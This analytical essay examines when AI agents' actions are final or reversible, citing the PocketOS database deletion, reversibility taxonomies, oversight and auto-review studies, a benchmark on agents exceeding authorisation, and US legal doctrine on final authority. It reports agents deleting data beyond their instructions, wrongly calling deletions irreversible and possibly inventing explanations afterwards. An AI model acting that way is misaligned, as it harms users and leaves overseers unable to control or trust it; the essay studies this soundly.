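On a strict reading, discretion is something one person confers on another, as Dworkin's phrase *final authority* suggests. Crane gave his agent a job in staging and never asked it to decide whether PocketOS should keep its database. Similarly, if a cashier throws the till into a river, the shop can't get the money back, but nobody would say the cashier had discretion over whether to keep the till. The agent, like the cashier, disobeyed. This reading fits Dworkin's text well and avoids the odd suggestion that an agent gains authority over something by destroying it.

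On a functional reading, whoever builds a system without review gives the agent the final decision, regardless of its instructions. Suppose a bank gives a clerk sole control of its payments and tells him to ask before sending more than $500. If nothing in the system makes him ask, he decides in practice whether a $5,000 payment goes out. The bank's customers will care more about that than about his instructions. Crane similarly says that system prompts, a model's standing instructions, are "advisory, not enforcing".

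The functional reading also makes it harder for a company to write "always ask first" in a prompt and then claim that it kept control. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that the researcher Kate Crawford, at a technology conference a week after Yue's posts, used that term for companies' habit of saying that the algorithm did it. A company could abuse the strict reading this way by pointing to its instructions and saying that the agent acted on its own. But the functional reading can be abused too, because "it was at the agent's discretion" can also sound like an excuse.

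The phrase "hands over" is the weak point of the functional reading, because Crane did not know what the token could do and the agent had to go looking for it. Someone who leaves car keys on a café table has been careless, but hasn't given the thief permission to drive. The functional reading does establish that the agent had a *power* and that people had built the system in which it had that power, but whether they are to blame is a separate question.

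The PocketOS case is a poor example of discretion in the second sense on either reading. On the strict reading, the agent never had the authority to decide. On the functional reading, its action was final only in the sense that PocketOS could not undo it alone, since Railway was able to restore the data.

#### An agent that pays refunds

The two readings are easier to compare if the agent does have authority. Suppose a shop authorises an agent to pay refunds on valid claims. Each refund reaches the customer's account immediately, the shop knows this, and nobody can recall the money.

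A customer claims for a broken kettle and sends a photograph of a different model. The agent misses this and pays. On both readings, this is a final decision by the agent, and a wrong one. The shop had the agent decide claims and knew that its payments would be final, so it gave the agent final authority, even if nobody used those words.

If the agent pays a claim that it has already identified as forged, the payment is still its final decision. A strict reader may say that the agent had no discretion here because the shop forbade the payment. But the shop also forbade the kettle refund, because it told the agent to pay only valid claims. If every forbidden refund fell outside the agent's authority, the agent would have authority only when it was right, and nobody could ever use discretion badly. Dworkin's sergeant can disobey the order to pick experienced men and still have the last word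 on who goes. The strict reading therefore has to separate instructions about which matters the agent may decide from instructions about how to decide them, and paying the forged claim breaks an instruction about how to decide.

The two readings differ when a supplier emails to complain about an unpaid invoice and the agent pays him, although the shop never asked it to deal with invoices. On the strict reading, this is simply disobedience, as at PocketOS. On the functional reading, the agent made the final decision on the invoice too, because its payment tool would send money to anyone. Both descriptions are accurate and useful to the shop, which should find out why the agent took on a matter outside its job and also limit the tool to paying customers with open claims.

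Some instructions are hard to classify. If the shop sets a $200 limit, it may mean that the agent has no authority to decide larger claims, or that the agent may decide them but must never pay more than $200. An agent that pays $300 has broken the limit either way. On the strict reading, though, it made a final decision only if the shop meant to let it decide larger claims, and the shop may never have considered which it meant.

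Finally, suppose the shop adds a policy that a manager may reverse any refund within 30 days, but doesn't change the payment system. Under this policy, the agent's refunds are no longer final. A strict reader can say, with some justification, that the shop has kept the final authority for itself, because the manager can still rule that a claim was invalid, correct the customer's record and ask for the money back. But if the customer refuses, the manager is in much the same position as Yue was at 6:03 p.m., with the right to overrule the agent but no effective way to do it.

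## How can one tell whether an agent's action can be undone?

The agents at PocketOS and Replit both described their deletions as irreversible, and both were wrong. People can make the opposite mistake by assuming that an undo command will put everything back. Anyone deciding where an agent needs a checkpoint has to work out, before the agent acts, which of its actions people could undo.

The descriptions attached to tools are of limited help. Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI systems to other software. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four hints that developers can attach to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes destroy something or just add to it, whether it is safe to repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. None of them covers whether anyone can undo a call. Sending an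 email only adds a message, but the sender can't make the recipient forget it. Deleting a file is destructive but does little harm if there is a good copy.

Developers can also leave the hints out or fill them in falsely. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* warns that the hints may not describe a tool faithfully, and that software should never rely on hints from an untrusted server when deciding whether to use a tool. (A server here is a program that offers tools to agents.)

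### Five classes and three conditions

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort tool calls by what it would take to recover from them. They drafted labels for 536 tools from 20 MCP servers.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The actor can put back the exact earlier state | 31 |
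| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 |

Exact restoration, R1, has three conditions. There must be a full record of the earlier state, such as a version history or a copy made before the call. The actor must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. (Waghmare and Sufi call the actor the "principal", though it may be the agent itself.)

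The PocketOS deletion belonged in R3 at best, because only Railway's staff could restore the data.

The condition about outsiders exists because a backup can't remove what people have learned. Suppose an agent posts a patient's test results on a public forum and deletes the post a minute later. The forum looks as it did before, but anyone who read the post still knows the results. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put every intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. This makes a routine email to a supplier irreversible too. Many irreversible acts are harmless, since the classes measure only whether someone can undo an act.

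They treat incidental notifications more leniently. If an agent moves a calendar entry and the software automatically tells the guests, they classify the action by whether the agent can move the entry back. This convention is practical because a lot of software sends notifications. But a guest who has read the notice knows its contents just as well as if the agent had written to her.

### Restoring and compensating

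An agent that creates a table in SQLite, a small database program, can usually undo this by deleting the table. But if the table numbers its rows automatically, SQLite also creates an internal table to keep count, and Waghmare and Sufi found that this internal table remains, empty, after the first one is deleted. Hardly anyone would mind, but the database isn't back in its earlier state, so deleting the table compensates for creating it rather than fully undoing it.

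Database researchers worked out the idea of compensation decades ago. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a store. The store gives her a refund or store credit. But the sale may already have prompted an order for new stock and put her on a mailing list, so the store also has to decide whether to cancel the order and whether to take her off the list. The right compensation depends on the store's policy as well as its software.

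Who has to find the result acceptable also matters. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the actor does, which seems too lenient because someone else may bear the remaining loss. For example, a store may be satisfied with giving credit to a customer who wanted her money back.

Compensation can be better than restoring the earlier state, though, because restoration can wipe out the effects of other transactions that have already relied on the mistaken one. Korth and colleagues intended compensation for such cases, to leave those effects in place.

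### A colleague's later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem on text files. They made an edit as an agent might, sometimes had a second writer change the file afterwards, and then tried to undo the first edit in three ways. The first method restored a copy saved before the edit. The second restored that copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to remove only the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four versions of the file they used.

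| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

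Restoring the saved copy always returned the file to its starting state. If the researchers had checked only for that, they would have counted a restoration that erased a colleague's work as a perfect recovery.

With Git, the result could be worse. Git stores changes in batches called commits, and a common way to undo the latest one is to move the project's history back one step. If a colleague has made a commit since the agent did, this removes the colleague's commit from the history and leaves the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk. The same undo also failed when the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work. The files came back, but Git had lost its record that a merge was in progress. The registry labels committing R1, and Waghmare and Sufi accept that the label needs a condition.

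A similar loss occurred in SQLite. After the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database match its original state but also destroyed the row.

A label can also understate how reversible an action is. The registry puts SQLite's tool for changing data in R4, because each change becomes permanent before the tool reports back. But the researchers could restore the old value if they had saved it and nobody had changed the same row in the meantime. If somebody had, the researchers' procedure left the newer value alone.

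Even closing a browser tab can be undone in some cases and not in others. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three. They ran the browsers in different ways, so the browser may not be the cause of Safari's different result. The registry has only one label for closing a tab, so the label can't be right for every page.

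All of these tests used made-up data and situations picked to probe particular claims. In the file and database tests, one writer always finished before the next began. The results show that recovery can fail in these ways, but not how often it does.

### What 536 draft labels can show

In the registry, 62 percent of tools only read. Of the 203 that do more, 115 (57 percent) are in R4. This figure doesn't measure the share of agents' changes that are irreversible, because the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it. The labels are also drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance.

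Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels in their registry with the MCP hints for the 481 tools whose hints they could verify. To translate the hints into classes, they put read-only tools in R0 and any other tools that deal with outside parties in R4. Of the rest, they put destructive tools in R3 and the others in R1. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints implied a more serious class for 85 of these and a milder one for 33. Ten tools labeled irreversible in the registry had read-only hints.

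All 13 R2 tools in the comparison had to mismatch, because no combination of hints leads to R2. For the other mismatches, either the hints or the registry could be wrong, and the comparison can't show which.

Sufi also reviewed a sample of 150 tools. He declined to rate two for lack of evidence and agreed with the registry on 75 of the other 148. He gave 67 tools a more serious class than the registry did and six a milder one. The check wasn't independent, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved most of his ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them.

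The 51 percent match also understates how often he would have agreed across the whole registry, because the sample included every tool in the small, difficult classes R1 and R2. Weighting his agreement in each class by the size of that class raises the match to about 74 percent. Neither percentage measures accuracy, because nobody has established the right answers.

Sufi agreed with 28 of the 34 R0 labels he checked and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but with only one of the 31 R1 labels, and he put the other 30 in a more serious class. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent may carry out R1 actions first and tell people afterwards. If Sufi was right about those 30, an agent following the draft labels could make changes that it should have asked about first. Much of the disagreement seems to come from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

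The labels are still useful as claims that people can test. "A soft reset undoes a commit" was specific enough for the researchers to find a case where it fails. (They also replayed recorded agent runs to estimate how many approval requests such labels would cause.)

### The cost of changing one's mind

A user may want to undo an agent's work because she has changed her mind, even if the agent made no mistake. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, ask what it costs an agent to take in a new instruction halfway through a task. They divide actions into four classes:

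- **Idempotent (I):** the action leaves the outside world unchanged, like reading a file.
- **Reversible (R):** another action exactly undoes it, as deleting a file undoes creating it.
- **Compensable (K):** nothing exactly undoes it, but a further action leads to a state that is acceptable under the new instruction, like cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- **Irreversible (X):** no compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive, as with a settled payment.

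The name "idempotent" is misleading, because the word normally describes an action that has the same result no matter how many times one repeats it. Deleting a file fits that description, but it changes the world.

Their Irreversibility Cost Principle applies when an action the agent has already taken conflicts with the new instruction. If the action is idempotent, there is nothing to undo. If it is reversible, the only cost is that of undoing it, which is usually small. If it is compensable, some cost is unavoidable. If it is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instruction. A more capable model can't avoid these costs once the agent has acted. People can reduce them by building tools with better ways to cancel actions, or by having the agent leave irreversible steps until late in the task.

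The proof is short because each case follows from the definition of its class. The principle therefore depends on classifying actions correctly, which can be hard. Suppose an agent emails party invitations with the wrong date. Whether the email is compensable depends on the agent's instructions. If the host just wants her guests to come on the right day, a second email makes up for the first. If she has decided that the party should be a surprise for one of those guests, no second email will help, and the first is irreversible. Class X also includes both actions that can't be compensated for and actions whose compensation costs too much, though someone with enough money might still choose to pay for the latter.

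#### Three costly actions in ten?

Zhai and colleagues then try to predict the costs from the agent's tools. They write ρ for the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They claim that in a run of n actions, the expected number with unavoidable costs is at least (1 − ρ)n. For example, if seven of an agent's ten tools are idempotent or reversible, then ρ = 0.7, and the bound for ten actions is (1 − 0.7) × 10 = 3.

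They give no proof of this bound, and it doesn't follow from the principle. The share ρ describes the tools available to the agent, whereas n counts the actions it took. An agent with these ten tools might read ten files and touch none of the three riskier tools, which gives zero compensable or irreversible actions. Another might send ten emails, which gives ten. If a fraction q of the agent's actions are compensable or irreversible, the number is qn, and the bound holds only if q is at least 1 − ρ. Here the agent would have to use the three riskier tools for at least 30 percent of its actions. An agent that reads a lot before changing anything could easily fall below that.

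Their own experiments contain a counterexample. In one run with ρ = 0.25, an agent was planning an event, and after nine actions the user replaced the indoor dinner with an outdoor barbecue. The bound gives 0.75 × 9 = 6.75 costly actions, but there was only one. The low count resulted from the setup, because the researchers had designed every scenario so that the first eight steps were idempotent or reversible.

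The bound also leaves out whether the actions conflict with the new instruction. If the agent has sent three emails and the user's change affects one of them, only that email needs a correction.

The paper states three assumptions, but they support a different result, about how far back an agent should go. Zhai and colleagues recommend going back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. This requires the least compensation and work if going back further never saves either, and if only compensable and irreversible actions can interfere with the new plan. In tests with simulated tools and 144 runs per method, the rule scored about as well as starting again from scratch (3.07 against 3.17 on a five-point scale) and discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again.

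The assumption about what can interfere with an undo looks doubtful for shared work. An edit to a document may be reversible at first but become irreversible when a colleague edits the same line, as in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests. A reversibility class assigned to the tool in advance won't reflect that change.

### Finding the way back before acting

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, present software that looks for a way to undo an action before letting the agent take it. A person first writes down, for each tool that changes something, which other tools could reverse its effects and what they would fail to recover. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR combines these entries with the current state of the records and tries to assemble a sequence of recovery steps. Every step gets a score from 0 to 1:

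- A step that exactly reverses the action scores w, the author's confidence in that entry.
- If recovery works only under some condition, the step scores w if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
- A compensating step scores w × (1 − l), where l is the weight that the author gave to what is lost, such as a fee.
- If the action uses something up for good or has effects outside the system, the score is 0.

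A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, an agent might propose changing a flight when changing it back would incur a fee. If w is 0.95 and l is 0.10, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, and the call goes ahead. If the proposal also included emailing a certificate to the customer, the score would be 0.

A graded score can express that one compensation loses more than another, which R2 and class K can't do. But a single number mixes different things. A score of 0.80 could mean that the author is only fairly sure of an exact inverse, or that she is certain of a compensation with a substantial loss. And because only the weakest step counts, five steps that each lose a tenth score the same as one. (POLAR does add up losses, but only to choose between recovery sequences that have already passed.)

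Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. POLAR improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, but most did worse on the retail ones. The tests measured task performance, not how much harm POLAR prevented, and POLAR did not test its recovery steps by running them.

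Even the gains on the airline tasks may have come mainly from blocking changes rather than from finding ways to undo them. In a separate test on one model, the researchers restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline entries contained none, since a customer who rebooks a cancelled trip gets a new reservation number, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

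In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, because it classified them as having effects outside the system. Korth and colleagues use returning goods as their example of compensation, and note that their method cannot abort a compensation once it has started. So a rule against irreversible actions may stop an agent from correcting an earlier mistake, if the correction is also irreversible.

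### Reversible by whom, until when, at what cost, and with what left over?

Suppose an agent books a hotel room for a traveller. A better label for the booking than "reversible" would be "The traveller can cancel on the hotel's website until 6 p.m. on Friday for $30, and the hotel will keep her name and email address."

The deadline for undoing an action may be an event instead of a time. Railway's customers now have 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but an edit to a shared file may be easy to undo only until a colleague next works on it. The label should include the effort of recovery as well as any fee, and make clear who bears them. The effects that remain after an action is undone may matter more than the fee. A traveller hiding from a violent ex-husband may not care about a $30 fee, but she may care very much that a hotel still has her name.

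Whether the agent had discretion in the second sense depends on who can undo the action. The R classes don't settle this, because they describe only what the actor can do. If the agent made the booking through an account that only it can use, and it can cancel for $30, the booking is in R2. But if the hotel will deal only with the account holder, no person can reverse the agent's decision, so it is final. If the agent can't cancel but the traveller can phone the hotel to do so, the booking is in R3, a more serious class, but the decision isn't final, because she can overrule it.

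## How often do AI agents act where no one can step in or reverse the act?

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI agents' final actions, which would require knowing, for each action, whether anyone could have refused it beforehand and whether anyone could undo it. The closest thing is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, where other companies' software uses its Claude models. Of these calls, 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way, and 80 percent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval requirement.

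Anthropic calls its headline numbers reassuring but adds that averages can hide riskier uses. The headline numbers also don't include the share of calls that were both irreversible and made with no human involved.

### Somewhere between zero and 8,000 calls

In this sample, about 8,000 calls (0.8 percent) were irreversible, and about 270,000 (27 percent) showed no sign of a human. Anthropic doesn't report how many calls were in both groups, so the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 percent of all calls.

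If irreversible calls lacked a human as often as other calls did, about 0.2 percent of calls (0.8 percent × 0.27), or roughly 2,200, would be both irreversible and without a human. But there's no good reason to assume this. The true share would be lower if companies add checkpoints mainly to irreversible actions, and higher if most irreversible calls come from automated systems that email customers all day.

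AI agents probably take at least some actions that no one can stop or reverse. Anthropic grouped similar tool calls and had Claude score them for autonomy from 1 to 10, with high scores for agents that seemed to operate independently. Calls that automatically sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6, and calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7. A sent reminder can't be reversed, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

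An irreversible call can also be the agent's final decision even when a person was involved. A user who asks an agent to sort out a complaint may have no chance to refuse the email that the agent sends to the customer. Even people who can refuse may not look closely. In a survey of 203 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved some kinds of action without close review.

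### What Claude could see

Claude also labeled which calls were irreversible and which involved a human, based on the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying data because of privacy constraints, but they checked the labels against internal data where possible. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, for example when a person's message was only content for the agent to moderate. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

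The figures may also overstate how often agents act irreversibly or without review, because customers' software can add review that Claude can't see. Suppose an insurer's agent calls a tool named "send letter", but the letter waits in a queue until a clerk releases it. The call looks irreversible and unreviewed from the conversation, though it is neither. Some of the calls were probably tests that had no effect on the world.

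The irreversibility label has a similar problem, since a conversation rarely shows what backups exist. Claude might well have labelled the PocketOS deletion irreversible, as the agent did, even though Railway later restored the data. Claude might also have labelled an edit to a file reversible when no copy of the old version existed.

Waghmare and Sufi's registry put 21 percent of tools in its irreversible class, while Anthropic's much lower figure of 0.8 percent is a share of calls. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, and coding agents read and edit files repeatedly, which helps to explain the difference.

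The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher than the 0.8 percent share of calls. If an agent made 124 reversible calls on each task and then emailed a customer, every task would include an irreversible action even though only 0.8 percent of calls were irreversible. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample overrepresents work that takes many calls. It can't calculate the share of tasks because it has no reliable way to tell which API calls belong to the same session.

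### Other counts

No other developer or independent body appears to have published a comparable count of irreversible calls. Two later publications measure related things.

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, Codex, in internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work without asking. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to decide on all 720.

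Codex stopped for a person's decision in three of 10,000 cases. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the other actions were irreversible. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but inside it the agent can still overwrite the only copy of a file. Whether the 713 approved actions had a reviewer in Dworkin's sense depends on whether a second AI system with a veto counts as another official.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied agents' tools rather than their actions. Stein collected 177,436 public MCP tools and used download counts, available for about a quarter of them, to estimate how much developers used each kind. Tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026, which suggests that agents can do more that might need undoing. But downloads don't show how often agents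 call a tool, and this category includes tools for editing files as well as tools for sending money. The figures also don't show whether anyone reviews what the tools do.

### More auto-approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's study has better data on how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, because Anthropic can follow whole sessions. Users must approve each action by default, but they can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rises to over 40 percent.

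Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupt about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 percent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. On the public API, humans are involved in 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee their agents, but do so by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than by approving each step. It takes effective oversight to mean "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and therefore advises against rules that require a person to approve every action.

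Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The two averages may also describe different people, since some experienced users might turn on auto-approval and rarely look, while others approve each step and interrupt often. Not all interruptions come from people watching for mistakes. Users interrupted to add missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, but in 17 percent because Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, and in 7 percent because they already had enough help to continue alone.

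The interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that software practitioners tend to supervise an agent less as they grow more confident in it. This fits the rise in auto-approval but gives less support to the idea that they keep watching closely. Active oversight can also miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

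Stanford researchers Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) later measured interruptions independently of Anthropic. For *SWE-chat*, they collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. About 69 percent of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7 percent, they objected to the agent's output by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. So they objected to finished work about ten times as often as they interrupted work in progress. With code, the developer can usually discard the new version, but an objection to an email the agent has already sent comes too late.

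### When an interruption comes too late

To prevent an action by interrupting, a person has to notice what the agent is about to do and stop it before it acts. The agent at PocketOS needed only one command, so Crane could hardly have stopped it in time even if he had been watching. Yue had a better chance with her inbox because the agent was working through many emails, and stopping it halfway would still have saved the rest.

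Noticing the right moment to step in is also harder when an agent works for a long time, because few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case one command is a mistake. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Baumann and colleagues put their own 99.9th percentile at almost an hour.

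Anthropic's argument is therefore convincing for work that people can undo. If an agent rewrites a file badly and the old version is still there, the user loses little by noticing ten minutes later. But for an irreversible action, the time "when it matters" is before the call, so the user needs a checkpoint or enough warning to stop it. At the rate in Anthropic's sample, a checkpoint only on irreversible calls would stop the agent about once every 125 calls.

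An agent can also give people a chance to step in by pausing to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11 percent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Baumann and colleagues write that agents rarely stop to ask. These findings could both be true, since users rarely interrupt either. But the agent must ask before it takes an irreversible action, because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, asking afterward only notifies people and gives them no control.

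### Exceeding authority in 19.2 percent of runs

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how often agents do things their users have not authorised. They developed 44 documented cases into 286 tasks. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. If the agent posts a reply from the user's account, it has exceeded its authority, even if it also finds the right fix.

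They ran the 286 tasks with four AI models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, for 6,864 runs in total. The test environment did not block the forbidden actions, but the agent could always complete the task without them. The agent could also contact a simulated user, who answered questions and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed, but never stepped in unasked. Another model then judged each run. A human checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 97 of them on whether the agent had exceeded its authority.

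Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort). In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than when malicious instructions were planted in their surroundings (17.6 percent).

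Zhang and colleagues built their test tasks from known failures and added pressures that tempt agents to overstep, so they go too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The rate in everyday use could be much lower, but they may also have missed some violations, because they looked only for forbidden actions they had listed in advance.

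The 19.2 percent figure also doesn't measure how often agents had the final say, because an agent can exceed its authority whether or not anyone can reverse the act. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reacts to its user's own pull request (a proposed change to shared code) without permission. This exceeds its authority, but the user can presumably remove the reaction with a click. If the agent posts the user's confidential code on a forum, it also exceeds its authority, but the act is irreversible. A shop's agent that pays a valid refund stays within its authority even if nobody can recall the money.

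An agent can also try to exceed its authority without having the final say. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants approved between 40 and 67 percent of permission requests for actions that exceeded the agent's authority, depending on how the researchers had set up the permissions. Those approval rates are worrying, but the participants could still refuse.

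Multiplying 19.2 percent by Anthropic's 0.8 percent therefore wouldn't give a sound estimate of how often agents take unauthorised actions that nobody can undo. The first figure is a share of test runs and the second a share of individual calls in real use, and nobody knows whether agents overstep more or less often when an action is irreversible. Zhang and colleagues compared tasks in which overstepping caused direct harm with tasks in which it didn't, but harmful actions aren't necessarily irreversible. The rates of overstepping were 17.9 and 20.8 percent respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

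Agents that asked the simulated user something before completing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the framework, the level of effort and the subject area. This doesn't prove that asking caused the lower rate, because agents may ask more readily in situations where they would have behaved well anyway. In 66 runs, the agent consulted the user only after completing the task.

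## How does the law decide whose act an unreviewed decision is?

When an AI agent sends money or makes a contract without anyone checking, whoever loses by it will usually want to hold a company responsible. The company may reply that the agent acted on its own. Courts and legislatures dealt with similar disputes about officials, employees and ordinary software long before anyone sold AI agents, and the result often depended on whether someone reviewed the decision or could have. But a lack of review can make a decision the organisation's own in one area of law and, in another, mean that the organisation never made a decision.

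### A layoff in St. Louis

James Praprotnik was an architect for the city of St. Louis. In 1980 his supervisors suspended him for 15 days for taking outside work without approval. He appealed to the city's Civil Service Commission, which found the penalty too harsh and gave him back his pay. His managers then rated him lower, moved him to another agency where he did mostly clerical work, and laid him off in 1983. Praprotnik sued the city and three managers, claiming that they had punished him for his appeal. The jury cleared the managers but ordered the city to pay.

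A private employer is usually liable for wrongs its employees commit on the job, but under section 1983, a federal civil rights statute, a city is liable only for its own policies. A single decision can count as the city's policy if it comes from an official with final authority to make policy on that subject, because no one above that official can say the city's policy is something else. In *City of St. Louis v. Praprotnik* (1988), a city employee sued under section 1983, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether his managers had that authority.

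The appeals court had thought so because nobody higher up examined whether their transfers and layoffs were justified, and the Commission deferred heavily to them. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, explained that when an official works under policies someone else made, only those policies, not the official's departures from them, are the city's act. She added that city policymakers who can review a subordinate's decision have kept the power to measure it against their own policies. The city charter required personnel decisions to rest on merit and gave the Commission the final say on appeals.

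O'Connor's point about departures from policy applies even where nobody reviews the decision. Justice William Brennan illustrated this with an example from an earlier case. If a county board sets employment policy but lets the sheriff alone hire and fire, the county isn't liable when he fires someone unconstitutionally, because the board never decided to act unlawfully. The sheriff has discretion in the second sense over who works for him, but his decision would be the county's policy only if he also had the authority to set its rules on hiring and firing, which comes closer to strong discretion.

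A reviewer's approval can make a decision the city's own, but only if the policymakers approve "a subordinate's decision and the basis for it". If the Commission had upheld Praprotnik's layoff because it believed that the money had run out, it would have approved a layoff made for budget reasons, not one made for revenge. O'Connor wrote that going along with a subordinate's decisions, or failing to look into the reasons for them, doesn't give the subordinate the power to make policy.

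Brennan agreed that the city should win but thought this test unrealistic. He argued that a subordinate's decision is in effect final if reviewers never use their powers or have very narrow ones. The Commission had refused even to hear Praprotnik's appeal against his transfer, because his pay and grade hadn't changed. Brennan complained that under O'Connor's test "even the hollowest promise of review" would deprive nearly all city officials of final authority. (Regulators face a similar problem in data protection, where they must decide whether a person was really involved in an automated decision.) O'Connor replied that cities can't predict how a jury will assess their "actual power structures". As UMKC School of Law summarises her test, judges look for the final policymaker in statutes, ordinances and formal delegations, unless the plaintiff can prove a practice so widespread and permanent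 that it counts as a custom.

The disagreement between O'Connor and Brennan resembles the one between the strict and functional readings of Dworkin. O'Connor looks for the person who has the last word by rule, and Brennan for the person who has it in practice. O'Connor's test would strongly favor a company, which could point to a policy that lets managers review any refund, admit that none of them ever did, and still argue that a wrongful refund was merely the agent's departure from company rules.

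That argument would take *Praprotnik* well beyond its purpose, which was to limit what cities owe under one federal statute. It also overlooks that Praprotnik could sue the managers personally, and did, so a ruling that the city hadn't acted still left him someone to sue. Nobody can sue an AI agent, because it isn't a legal person and has no money of its own. It's also harder to approve the "basis" of an agent's decision than of a manager's, since the agent may have made up its explanation afterwards, as the PocketOS agent may have done.

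### Patent judges without a superior

In 2011 Congress created a procedure for challenging patents before panels of administrative patent judges at the US Patent and Trademark Office. A panel ruled against a patent owned by Arthrex, a maker of medical devices, and Arthrex challenged the judges' appointments. The US Constitution requires the President to nominate principal officers and the Senate to confirm them, but Congress can let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed the patent judges.

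The office's Director, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, could influence the judges by issuing guidance, choosing who sat on a panel, and declining to open a case. But the statute allowed only the judges' own board to rehear a panel's decision. The judges' decisions were therefore final within the executive branch, though a court could still reverse them on appeal.

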